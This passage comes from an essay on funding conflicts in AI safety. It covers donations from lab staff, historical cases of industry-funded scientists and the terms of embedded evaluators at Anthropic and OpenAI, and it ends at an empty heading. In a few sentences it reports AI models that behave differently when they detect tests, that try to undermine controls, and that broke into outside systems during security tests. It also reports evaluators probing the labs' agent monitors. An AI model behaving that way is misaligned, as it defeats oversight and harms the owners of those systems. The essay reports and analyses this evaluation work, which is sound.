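The assumption about Coefficient is invented for the example. The same calculation for a real grantee would require knowing where Coefficient's money came from that year, which is not always easy to find out. For example, according to Pollard, Moskovitz and Tuna have not disclosed which nonprofit received their Anthropic stake in 2025.

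An exposure of 50% shows how much money the nonprofit could lose if the shareholders all took offense or their shares became worthless. It doesn't mean that the nonprofit will soften its criticism of the labs. One employee who gives $1 million is more likely to stop giving than fifty employees who give $20,000 each are to all stop together. However, the fifty work for the same company, hear the same news and probably know one another, so their decisions are not independent.

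Donations can also change the amount of criticism without making any critic hold back. If donors prefer groups whose work helps Anthropic operate more safely, those groups will hire more people and publish more, while groups that want Anthropic to stop will stay small and the public will hear less from them. This could happen even if everyone involved is sincere. Some people in the community call this a form of capture, and others reply that donors are just funding what they believe in.

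### The groups that would not sign

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has said that something like self-censorship is already happening. His organization was behind the November 2026 statement that called Anthropic unsafe. He said some groups agreed with the statement but would not sign it because they feared for their relationships or funding. He did not name any of the groups or describe a threat by Anthropic, its employees or any donor. As of early December, no group appears to have publicly confirmed or denied his account.

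Hendrycks was well placed to hear such reasons because his organization was collecting the signatures. But an organizer would rather believe that people didn't sign out of fear than that they found the statement unconvincing. A group with doubts about the wording might have mentioned its funding to avoid an argument. Hendrycks also grouped relationships with funding, so it is unclear from his claim how many groups were worried about money. The distinction matters because new donors would not help someone who was afraid of losing a friend at Anthropic.

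The statement came out in the week of the share listing, a few months before most Anthropic staff could start donating. Nonprofits that hoped for those donations had an obvious reason not to annoy the staff. To find out whether this led groups to decline, a researcher could ask them in confidence why they declined and whether they expected gifts from the staff. If groups that expected nothing declined just as often, and for the same reasons, the hope of funding would be a poor explanation.

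### What nonprofits and donors can do

The simplest remedy is to refuse the money. METR told Transformer in March 2026 that it had turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses donations from frontier labs and their employees. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, outside reviewers of the company's safety claims should have no financial interest in Anthropic, which strengthens the case for refusal. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do these reviews.

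Refusing the money may leave a nonprofit more dependent on its other funders. If the hypothetical nonprofit turned down its $1 million from lab staff, its budget would fall to $3 million. It would still receive $1 million of lab wealth through Coefficient, so the share of its budget that comes from lab wealth would fall only from 50% to 33%. Coefficient's share would rise from a half to two thirds, and depending that much on a single funder could also make the nonprofit cautious.

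Finding many donors helps with that problem. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he expects midsize donors to play a large role. Individuals can also fund lobbying, controversial campaigns and other work that a foundation can't fund or avoids to protect its reputation. For a critic of Anthropic, though, twenty donors in different industries help more than a hundred at Anthropic. Recruiting many donors also takes time that a small group could spend on research.

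Multi-year grants give a critic time to publish and to look for other money if a donor objects. They work best when the donor pays the whole sum at the start. If the donor promises three annual payments, it can stop after the first, and the critic may become cautious as renewal approaches. The grant should also be unrestricted. An organization that can spend its money only on testing models may have nothing left to pay for a report on why the tests were inadequate. However, the donor may have to keep supporting a group whose work turns out to be poor.

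When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, nonprofits that had counted on grants from its charitable fund did not get them, and some had to return money they had already received. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a program to detect new pathogens, told Transformer that this would not happen with gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. He is probably right about gifts that nonprofits have already received, but they could still lose money that has only been pledged.

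Donors can also give through an intermediary that chooses the grantees, such as Coefficient or Longview Philanthropy. An Anthropic employee who puts money into a shared fund cannot easily punish one critic, and the critic may never learn who the donor was. But the intermediary has to keep its donors happy, and if it becomes nervous about criticism of Anthropic, dozens of groups could lose money at once. Julian Hazell of Coefficient has suggested that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants, so there are few people to share these decisions. An intermediary would protect critics better if it barred donors from vetoing grants and published that rule.

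Nonprofits and intermediaries could also publish the share of their money that comes from each lab's employees and shareholders, so that readers could work out exposures like the 50% above without guessing. Publishing the figure wouldn't reduce the dependence, and gifts through donor-advised funds can be anonymous, so a nonprofit may have to ask the fund or report some money as unknown. Still, it takes little effort. In March 2026, Transformer found that Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees. This does not show that any of the three had taken such money.

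An evaluator of a lab's safety claims should probably refuse gifts from that lab's staff, because readers have to trust its verdict and often cannot check it. It seems reasonable for advocates and independent researchers to accept small gifts if they publish the total and could afford to lose the money, since readers can judge their arguments for themselves.

Some donors may want their employer criticized. Many people joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and they would rather an outsider find a flaw in its safety tests than nobody find it. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with a colleague who had resigned over safety, and kept his job there. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has harshly criticized effective altruism, told Transformer that Anthropic's employees seem "morally motivated" and that he would be enthusiastic about them using their money to improve their own industry.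 He also warned that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks.

This reply is more convincing for reformist criticism than for abolitionist criticism, because donors who fund abolitionists would be helping to close the company they work for. Transformer thought that groups such as PauseAI and MIRI were unlikely to get much, though a small group needs only a few sympathetic donors among thousands of employees. One could check by comparing funding growth over several years for groups that want binding limits on the labs and for groups whose work the labs use. A gap would not prove that donors were protecting their shares, since they might think a ban was hopeless. The comparison cannot start until spring 2027, when most staff will be free to give.

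## What happened when industry-funded scientists criticized their funders

Funding from Anthropic's staff is too new for there to be a record of how it affects critics. Medicine, toxicology and radiation research have relied for much longer on funders with a stake in the results. Researchers have measured how sponsored work in medicine differs from other work, and there are good records of several disputes that began when a scientist reported something unwelcome to the sponsor.

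### How sponsored conclusions differ

Tobacco companies paid some of the scientists who wrote about passive smoking. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) compared these scientists' conclusions with those of other scientists, using 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Review articles summarize other people's studies, so their authors had broadly the same evidence. Two trained assessors, who did not know the hypotheses or who had written the articles, rated each article's quality and classified its conclusion. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the industry if they were known to have taken its money or participated in activities it sponsored.

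Thirty-nine of the reviews, or 37%, concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and industry-affiliated authors wrote 29 of those. After adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero found that industry affiliation was the only factor associated with this conclusion. The odds of reaching it were about 88 times as high for affiliated authors as for others. That estimate is imprecise, but the association is large even at the low end of the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 16 to 477.

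In *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, Stelfox and colleagues (1998) studied a dispute over the safety of a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs. They sorted articles published from March 1995 to September 1996 by their position on the drugs, then asked the authors about their financial ties to drug companies.

| Authors' position on the drugs | Ties to a maker of these drugs | Ties to any drug company |
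|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 96% | 100% |
| Neutral | 60% | 67% |
| Critical | 37% | 43% |

More than a third of the critics had ties to companies whose drugs they were criticizing, so taking a company's money did not stop everyone from criticizing it. Rival companies don't seem to have paid for the criticism, since just 6% of the critics had ties only to other drug companies and 57% had no ties at all.

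The broadest evidence comes from a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review covered 75 papers comparing more than 8,000 trials. Posts collected by Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, give a risk ratio of 1.27 for favorable results, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 of every 100 trials with other sponsors favored a product, we would expect about 64 of every 100 manufacturer-sponsored trials to favor it.

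This effect is much smaller than the one for passive smoking, even allowing for odds ratios looking larger than risk ratios. One likely reason is that review authors have more freedom in how they weigh the evidence than trial authors, who must report what they measured. Judging whether a lab's safety case is adequate is more like writing a review, so a critic's ties could matter more there than in a drug trial.

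### Whether money changes views or selects people

None of these comparisons shows that anyone changed their mind for money. In a hypothetical group of 100 scientists, 50 think a product is safe and 50 think it is harmful. The manufacturer gives grants to 20 of those who think it is safe. All of the funded scientists then call the product safe, compared with 30 of the 80 unfunded ones (38%). The funding seems to have had a large effect on opinion, even though nobody changed their mind.

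The grants could still distort what the public hears. If each funded scientist then publishes three papers and everyone else publishes one, 90 of the 140 papers (64%) will call the product safe, even though the field is evenly split. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this process "industrial selection". Its example is drug companies that funded heart researchers whose methods tended to make anti-arrhythmic drugs look safe and effective. The funding often made those researchers prominent in the field.

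Companies may also sponsor trials mostly of products they expect to do well, or design studies that are unlikely to find harm. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses a study of 206 publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 interventional studies funded only by industry reported an unfavorable result, compared with seven of the 19 that had mixed funding or no industry funding. Drinks companies could produce this pattern by choosing their research questions carefully, without influencing any scientists.

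The Cochrane review found that conclusions agreed with the paper's own results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies, with a risk ratio of 0.83. This finding is harder to explain by the choice of products or questions, because a good product might produce good results but would not make authors claim more than their results support. The comparison is based on only six papers, though, and the authors may have been enthusiasts before they had a sponsor.

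Separating the two effects would require following the same people before and after they received money, or giving out the money at random. Contracts that protect a scientist's independence help if money changes what people say, but they don't address selection, because the funded scientists already say what they believe. The remedy for selection is other funders who will support the people the industry passes over.

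### Industry money in AI research

Studies of industry funding in AI research have mostly measured how common it is and how much attention the funded work gets. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analyzed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, taking funding data mainly from the papers' acknowledgements. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The true shares are probably higher, because acknowledgements omit undeclared funding. Of the industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite other industry-funded work. Citation counts don't show whether the papers were more favorable to their funders.

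Gnewuch and Ruas also cite an earlier estimate that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that one article on AI policy did not disclose the for-profit affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

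Companies might also steer researchers away from awkward subjects. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers from AI companies and universities and found that high-risk deployment areas accounted for 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones. Academics neglected these areas almost as much, so corporate control of research can't be the whole explanation.

Better evidence comes from social media research, which involves some of the same companies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals. It looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, collaborated with their staff or received their money recently enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure. Of the 295 papers, 49% had such ties, but only 20% contained anything that would let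 a reader identify a link. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one of these ties.

Most individual authors had no industry tie, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of industry support. This fits the selection account, although companies may just return to researchers who do good work. Ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms behave. A similar pattern in AI safety would be plenty of research on how to test a model and little on whether the company should have trained it.

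None of these studies measured whether people who take money from AI labs judge the labs more gently. Researchers could adapt Barnes and Bero's method to test this. Assessors who did not know the authors' ties would sort published judgements of the labs' safety work, and someone else would record which authors had received lab money.

### Betty Dong and the thyroid drug

Flint Laboratories made Synthroid, which dominated a $600 million American market for thyroid hormone. In 1987 Flint approached Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), about comparing Synthroid with three competing products. Sternberg (1997) reported in *Release of Study Ends Drug Fracas* that Flint paid $250,000 for the study and chose Dong's team knowing she had already published favorable findings about Synthroid. The contract she signed in 1988 barred her from publishing the data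 without the company's written consent, a clause she thought was routine.

By the end of 1990, Dong's results showed that the four products were equivalent. Her team estimated that switching to the others could save up to $356 million a year. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had bought Flint, spent the next four years trying to discredit the study. Rennie (1997) gives the fullest account, in *Thyroid Storm*. Boots's staff had inspected the work about three times a year while it was under way and raised only small problems, but the company now listed scores of alleged flaws and complained to the university's chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems.

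The medical journal *JAMA* accepted Dong's paper and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995, but she withdrew it twelve days before publication. One university lawyer had told her that such clauses had never stopped a publication, but his successor warned that the university would not defend the researchers if the company sued. Company employees then published her data in another journal without crediting her team, and argued that the products were not equivalent after all. Their lead author was an associate editor of that journal.

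The company relented after the Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996 and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that it had misbranded Synthroid. *JAMA* published the paper in April 1997, more than six years after Dong had her results. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the company apologized for suppressing the study but still called it poorly designed. Patients sued over inflated prices, and according to The Nation the company offered close to $100 million to settle.

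Rennie was a deputy editor of *JAMA* and so had a stake in the dispute, but the university's investigations and the company's apology support the main points of his account. The case also shows that a funder can't guarantee favorable results by choosing the scientist, since the company picked one whose earlier work it liked and she still reported a result that hurt its sales.

### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

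Nancy Olivieri treated inherited blood diseases at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. She needed a corporate sponsor to continue testing deferiprone, a drug meant to remove the excess iron that builds up in patients who have many transfusions, and Apotex, a Canadian drug company, agreed to pay. The Canadian Association of University Teachers later sponsored an independent inquiry into what followed. The inquiry found that the 1993 contract for one of her two trials let Apotex control the release of data until a year after the trial ended. University policy allowed this. The contract for her other, longer-running trial had no such clause.

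Early in 1996, Olivieri saw in the data from the longer trial that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disputed this. The hospital's research ethics board accepted that she had a duty to tell her patients, but when she tried to do so, Apotex stopped both trials and threatened legal action if she told anyone. In February 1997 she identified a second risk, that the drug might worsen liver scarring. She told her patients and the regulators despite further warnings.

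Her former collaborator Gideon Koren kept his research funding from Apotex. He reanalyzed the trial data and published findings that the drug was safe and effective, without disclosing the company's support or mentioning the risks she had found. He also sent anonymous letters disparaging her and her supporters. Meanwhile, the University of Toronto was negotiating with Apotex over what would have been its largest donation ever. The inquiry concluded that neither the university nor the hospital gave Olivieri effective support until early 1999. That January the hospital removed her as director of her program, then restored her authority under an agreement in which it also promised to pay her legal costs if Apotex sued.

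Nathan and Weatherall (2002), in *Academic Freedom in Clinical Research*, report that two lawsuits against Nancy Olivieri sought a total of $20 million, and that Ontario's medical licensing body cleared her of every allegation. Thompson, Baird and Downie (2002), in their *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, treat the licensing body's decision as her exoneration. Nathan and Weatherall think it does not matter whether she was right about deferiprone, because she had good reason for concern and other doctors needed to be able to judge her evidence. European regulators licensed the drug in 1999, and the FDA approved it in 2011 for patients whose existing treatment was inadequate.

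### Tyrone Hayes and atrazine

Atrazine is a weedkiller that American corn farmers use heavily. In the late 1990s a consulting firm working for its main manufacturer, Novartis, hired Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, to test the chemical's effects on frogs. Hayes found signs that atrazine disrupted the sexual development of males. He left the project in November 2000, around the time Novartis's agricultural business became part of Syngenta. By his account, the sponsors had been stalling the work. He repeated the experiments with other funding and published the results in 2002. Some male tadpoles exposed to 0.1 parts per billion of atrazine, below the American drinking water limit of 3 parts per billion, grew into frogs with both testes and ovaries.

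Syngenta disputed the findings and funded other scientists, several of whom found no such effect. It also tried to discredit Hayes. Internal notes that became public through a lawsuit by Midwestern water systems listed this as a company goal and mentioned investigating his funding and his wife. Syngenta settled that lawsuit in 2012 for $105 million without admitting liability.

Hayes damaged his own position by sending Syngenta's staff crude and insulting emails. The company complained to Berkeley in 2010, and the university replied that he had agreed to stop using such language. He remained a professor there. Whether atrazine harms the sexual development of frogs is less settled than his supporters often suggest. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that it did not. The agency relied heavily on experiments that Syngenta had paid for, though two laboratories had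 carried them out to the EPA's specifications. Syngenta's campaign against Hayes was improper whether or not his findings were correct, but it is not evidence for them.

### John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin

The funder in this case, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), was a government agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so bad news about radiation was as unwelcome there as it would have been at a company. In 1963 the AEC set up a program at its Livermore laboratory to study the effects of radiation on health. John Gofman ran the program, and Arthur Tamplin was one of his colleagues.

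In 1969 the two men calculated what would happen if every American received the highest average dose that federal guidelines allowed. They estimated 16,000 extra cancer deaths a year, later raised the figure to 32,000, and called for a tenfold cut in the limit. The AEC and its supporters replied, correctly, that nuclear power exposed the public to only a tiny fraction of that dose, but this did not explain why the limit had to be so high.

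The laboratory soon took away all but one of Tamplin's staff of about a dozen. By Gofman's account, the AEC later stopped paying for his research on chromosomes and cancer, and he left in 1973. Officials denied punishing either man, but the timing makes it hard to accept that the cuts to Tamplin's staff were made for ordinary budgetary reasons.

In 1972 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the same dose would cause 3,000 to 15,000 deaths a year, most likely about 6,000, and judged the limit unnecessarily high. Gofman and Tamplin had therefore probably overestimated the deaths, but they were right that the limit was too loose. The AEC had meanwhile proposed much stricter limits on releases from reactors. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency.

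### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) studies how air pollution affects health. The EPA and the car industry set it up in 1980, and each has traditionally paid half of its core budget. The funders can suggest topics but do not run the studies. An independent board governs the institute, and a committee of scientists chooses the projects. A second committee, which has no part in choosing projects, reviews the finished work. HEI then publishes the study with the reviewers' commentary, whatever the result, and takes no position on policy.

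These rules faced a hard test in the late 1990s. Harvard researchers had found that people in cities with more fine-particle pollution died earlier, and the EPA used this work to justify a costly new air standard. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. They gave the data to HEI instead, which recruited an outside team to check the records, repeat the analysis and try other explanations. In 2000 the team reported that the original findings held up, so the study, which carmakers had helped pay for, strengthened the case for regulation.

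HEI has also published corrections that favored industry. In 2002, scientists working on one of its large studies discovered that a default setting in their software had inflated their results. The estimated rise in daily deaths for a standard increase in particle pollution fell from 0.41% to 0.27%, and HEI published the revised analyses. Industry and regulators could both trust HEI because it would correct an error in industry's favor and also confirm a finding that industry disliked.

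### Which protections carry over to AI safety

Dong had signed away her right to publish, and Olivieri had agreed to let Apotex control the data from one trial. Such terms were common at the time. Rennie cites a survey of university-industry research centers in which 35% of agreements let the sponsor delete information from publications and 53% let it delay them. HEI's funders had no such power. A typical donation to an AI safety nonprofit leaves it free to publish, so contract terms matter mainly for evaluators, whose agreements with the labs limit what they can reveal. The University of California's policy gave sponsors 30 days to comment, plus 60 more if they were filing a patent. A similar deadline would let a lab correct mistakes in an evaluation but not suppress the result.

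Publication rights were not enough to protect Olivieri, because Apotex threatened her over a risk she had found in the trial whose contract had no confidentiality clause. (Nathan and Weatherall reverse the two contracts, but the inquiry's account is more detailed.) Nathan and Weatherall propose that the original contract name an independent panel, acceptable to both sides, to mediate scientific disagreements. Such a panel would suit evaluators and labs, which can easily disagree about what a test shows.

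How easily a critic could continue without the sponsor depended partly on who controlled the data. Hayes could buy more frogs and atrazine, and Gofman and Tamplin could work from published studies. Dong's company already had her results and used them to publish first. In drug trials, sponsors usually have some control over the data. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials in The Lancet and found only one in which academic authors entered the data without help from the sponsor or its contractor.

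A critic who works from a lab's published safety report is in much the same position as Gofman and Tamplin. An evaluator is worse off, because it may be impossible to repeat a test on an unreleased model without the lab's help, and hard to tell whether the lab has supplied everything relevant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a dataset that Meta shared with academics who had no other data to check it against. The dataset left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences, and nobody noticed until after several papers based on it had come out. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose.

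The share of income from one sponsor matters for organizations as well as individuals. While Dong's paper was blocked, the American Thyroid Association debated writing to the company, by then called Knoll, to ask it to allow publication. Knoll provided more than 60% of the association's commercial sponsorship, and the members narrowly voted against sending the letter. Rennie suggested that societies limit how much of their funding comes from any single sponsor, for example to 5%. A nonprofit following that rule would need at least twenty funders, which few AI safety groups could find while Coefficient Giving supplies so much of the field's money.

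HEI breaks the 5% rule by a wide margin and has stayed credible, partly because its two main funders often want different answers. In medicine, mixed funding is also associated with fewer results that favor the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those that also had other funding. An AI safety group with two large donors who both own Anthropic shares would not get the same benefit. An institute funded jointly by the labs and a government, under a board that neither controlled, would be closer to HEI. It could check the labs' safety claims but would have to leave campaigning to others, because HEI's credibility depends partly on its silence about policy.

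Institutional backing made the biggest difference to what happened to each scientist. Berkeley kept Hayes despite Syngenta's complaint and his own behavior. UCSF defended Dong's science, then abandoned her when a lawsuit seemed likely. Olivieri relied at first on the Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defense organization for doctors, which spent heavily on her legal case while her hospital and university did little. Gofman and Tamplin worked in a laboratory their funder paid for, but Gofman was also a professor at Berkeley and could return there when he left. Few employees who criticize an AI lab have a second post like that. Most independent critics also lack tenure, and one expensive lawsuit might close a small nonprofit. A shared legal defense fund could therefore help them more than another research grant.

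Colleagues can also make things harder for a critic without any instruction from the company. Rennie suspected that some of Dong's fellow faculty members resented her because they hoped for drug company money themselves and worried that the dispute would drive sponsors away. AI safety groups hoping for donations from lab employees could come to resent a colleague who criticizes the labs for the same reasons.

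## What access is worth and whether critics lose it

Evaluators need a lab's help to test its unreleased models, so they have a practical reason not to offend it. Someone with a board seat, or a regular meeting with a lab's safety team, has a similar reason. The argument for restraint is that access gives a person information and influence that other outsiders lack, that public criticism makes the lab more likely to take that access away, and that losing it would do more harm than the criticism would do good. On this view, the person should keep quiet or complain in private.

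The last step depends on how likely the lab is to retaliate. Let V be the value of keeping the access, G the good that the criticism would do, and p the amount by which publishing raises the chance of losing access. Restraint makes sense only if:

p × V > G

If publishing a criticism raises the chance of losing access by 10 percentage points, silence is justified only if the access is worth more than ten times as much as the criticism. If the increase is 50 points, the access has to be worth more than twice as much. Showing that access is valuable is therefore not enough to justify silence. Nobody has measured the added risk or the relative value for an AI lab.

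### What the labs offer evaluators

Until recently, evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company before release, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the labs now accept much of it.

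Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives more of the terms. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, a term also reported in Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company can require them to redact information in categories set beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

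Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, named four organizations. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

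Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work. He was glad OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The agreements differ most in what the evaluators can publish. The table compares three of them with the older terms under which METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

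| Agreement | Can the lab veto the report? | What can the lab redact? | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's older terms with Anthropic | Yes | Any part of it | METR saw only the company's internal report |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | No | Sensitive information in set categories | Anthropic decides what fits the categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | No | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees tell it |
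| Transluce at OpenAI | No | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. It will disclose which of its access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

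In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could easily deter an employee who has something damaging to report. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

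### What evaluators have learned from access

One of the best examples is a discovery Anthropic made because METR had asked for evidence. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

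According to METR's *Updates*, its employees have also spent three weeks at a time attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. An outsider could hardly have done this work, and the labs can fix the flaws whether or not the public hears the details.

Access also let METR check a claim about recursive self-improvement. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called an overall speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

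METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the report, but METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe which ones mattered.

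Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Redactions do not always hide important information. In March, METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage. It concluded that revealing the passages would have had some downside for the company without telling the public much more about the risk. An evaluator that cannot publish the evidence can therefore still tell readers whether the missing parts matter, though this helps only those who trust the evaluator.

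### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR has criticized Anthropic in public while depending on it for access. In May 2026, it reviewed the company's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, and found that the argument did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026).

Anthropic's model had done so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that they were no longer informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. METR objected to the survey's size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it.

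METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. Anthropic was going to revise its report in response to METR's review, so METR published the original review alongside an updated one and told readers to consult the original. This let readers see what had been wrong with Anthropic's report before the revision.

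Anthropic continued to give METR access. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices the following month. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under the older terms, which gave Anthropic a veto. They report that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

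OpenAI has also kept working with METR after METR complained publicly. In 2025 METR said it had little time to test the company's o3 model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026 and then joined the embedded program.

These cases suggest that labs don't always punish criticism, but METR may not be typical. It is the best-known evaluator, its objections were technical, and it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The labs were also under political pressure after the Hugging Face breach and had promised the White House that they would work with outside auditors, so dropping METR that autumn would have looked bad. Anthropic might respond differently to a less famous group that called for it to stop training models, and the public would probably never hear about an evaluator that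 a lab decided not to invite.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has at least said that criticism is welcome. When Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticized the company in October, Amodei thanked him and answered him point by point. In the reply, which Mowshowitz reproduced in full, Amodei wrote that "something would be wrong" if a company of Anthropic's size were not harshly criticized almost every day. This is encouraging, but it was only one reply, and Calvin did not need Anthropic's models to do his work.

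An evaluator can also become cautious without being punished. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not veto the report, but METR let any of them withdraw partway through without the public finding out. METR admits that its need for good relationships affected this choice and others. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main conclusions.

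Leaving out a weak claim is usually good practice, and METR stands by what it published. But a researcher with no relationship with the company to protect might have checked the claim further instead of dropping it. One reader replied that the evaluator needs that relationship more than the company does.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes a harsher version of this complaint. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff have closer social ties to the company than an accountant could have to a client. METR discloses such ties, and has shared a research center with lab employees. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic gave up its veto, which answers part of the complaint, but it can still end the arrangement. The company plans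 to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their independence.

### Helen Toner's paper

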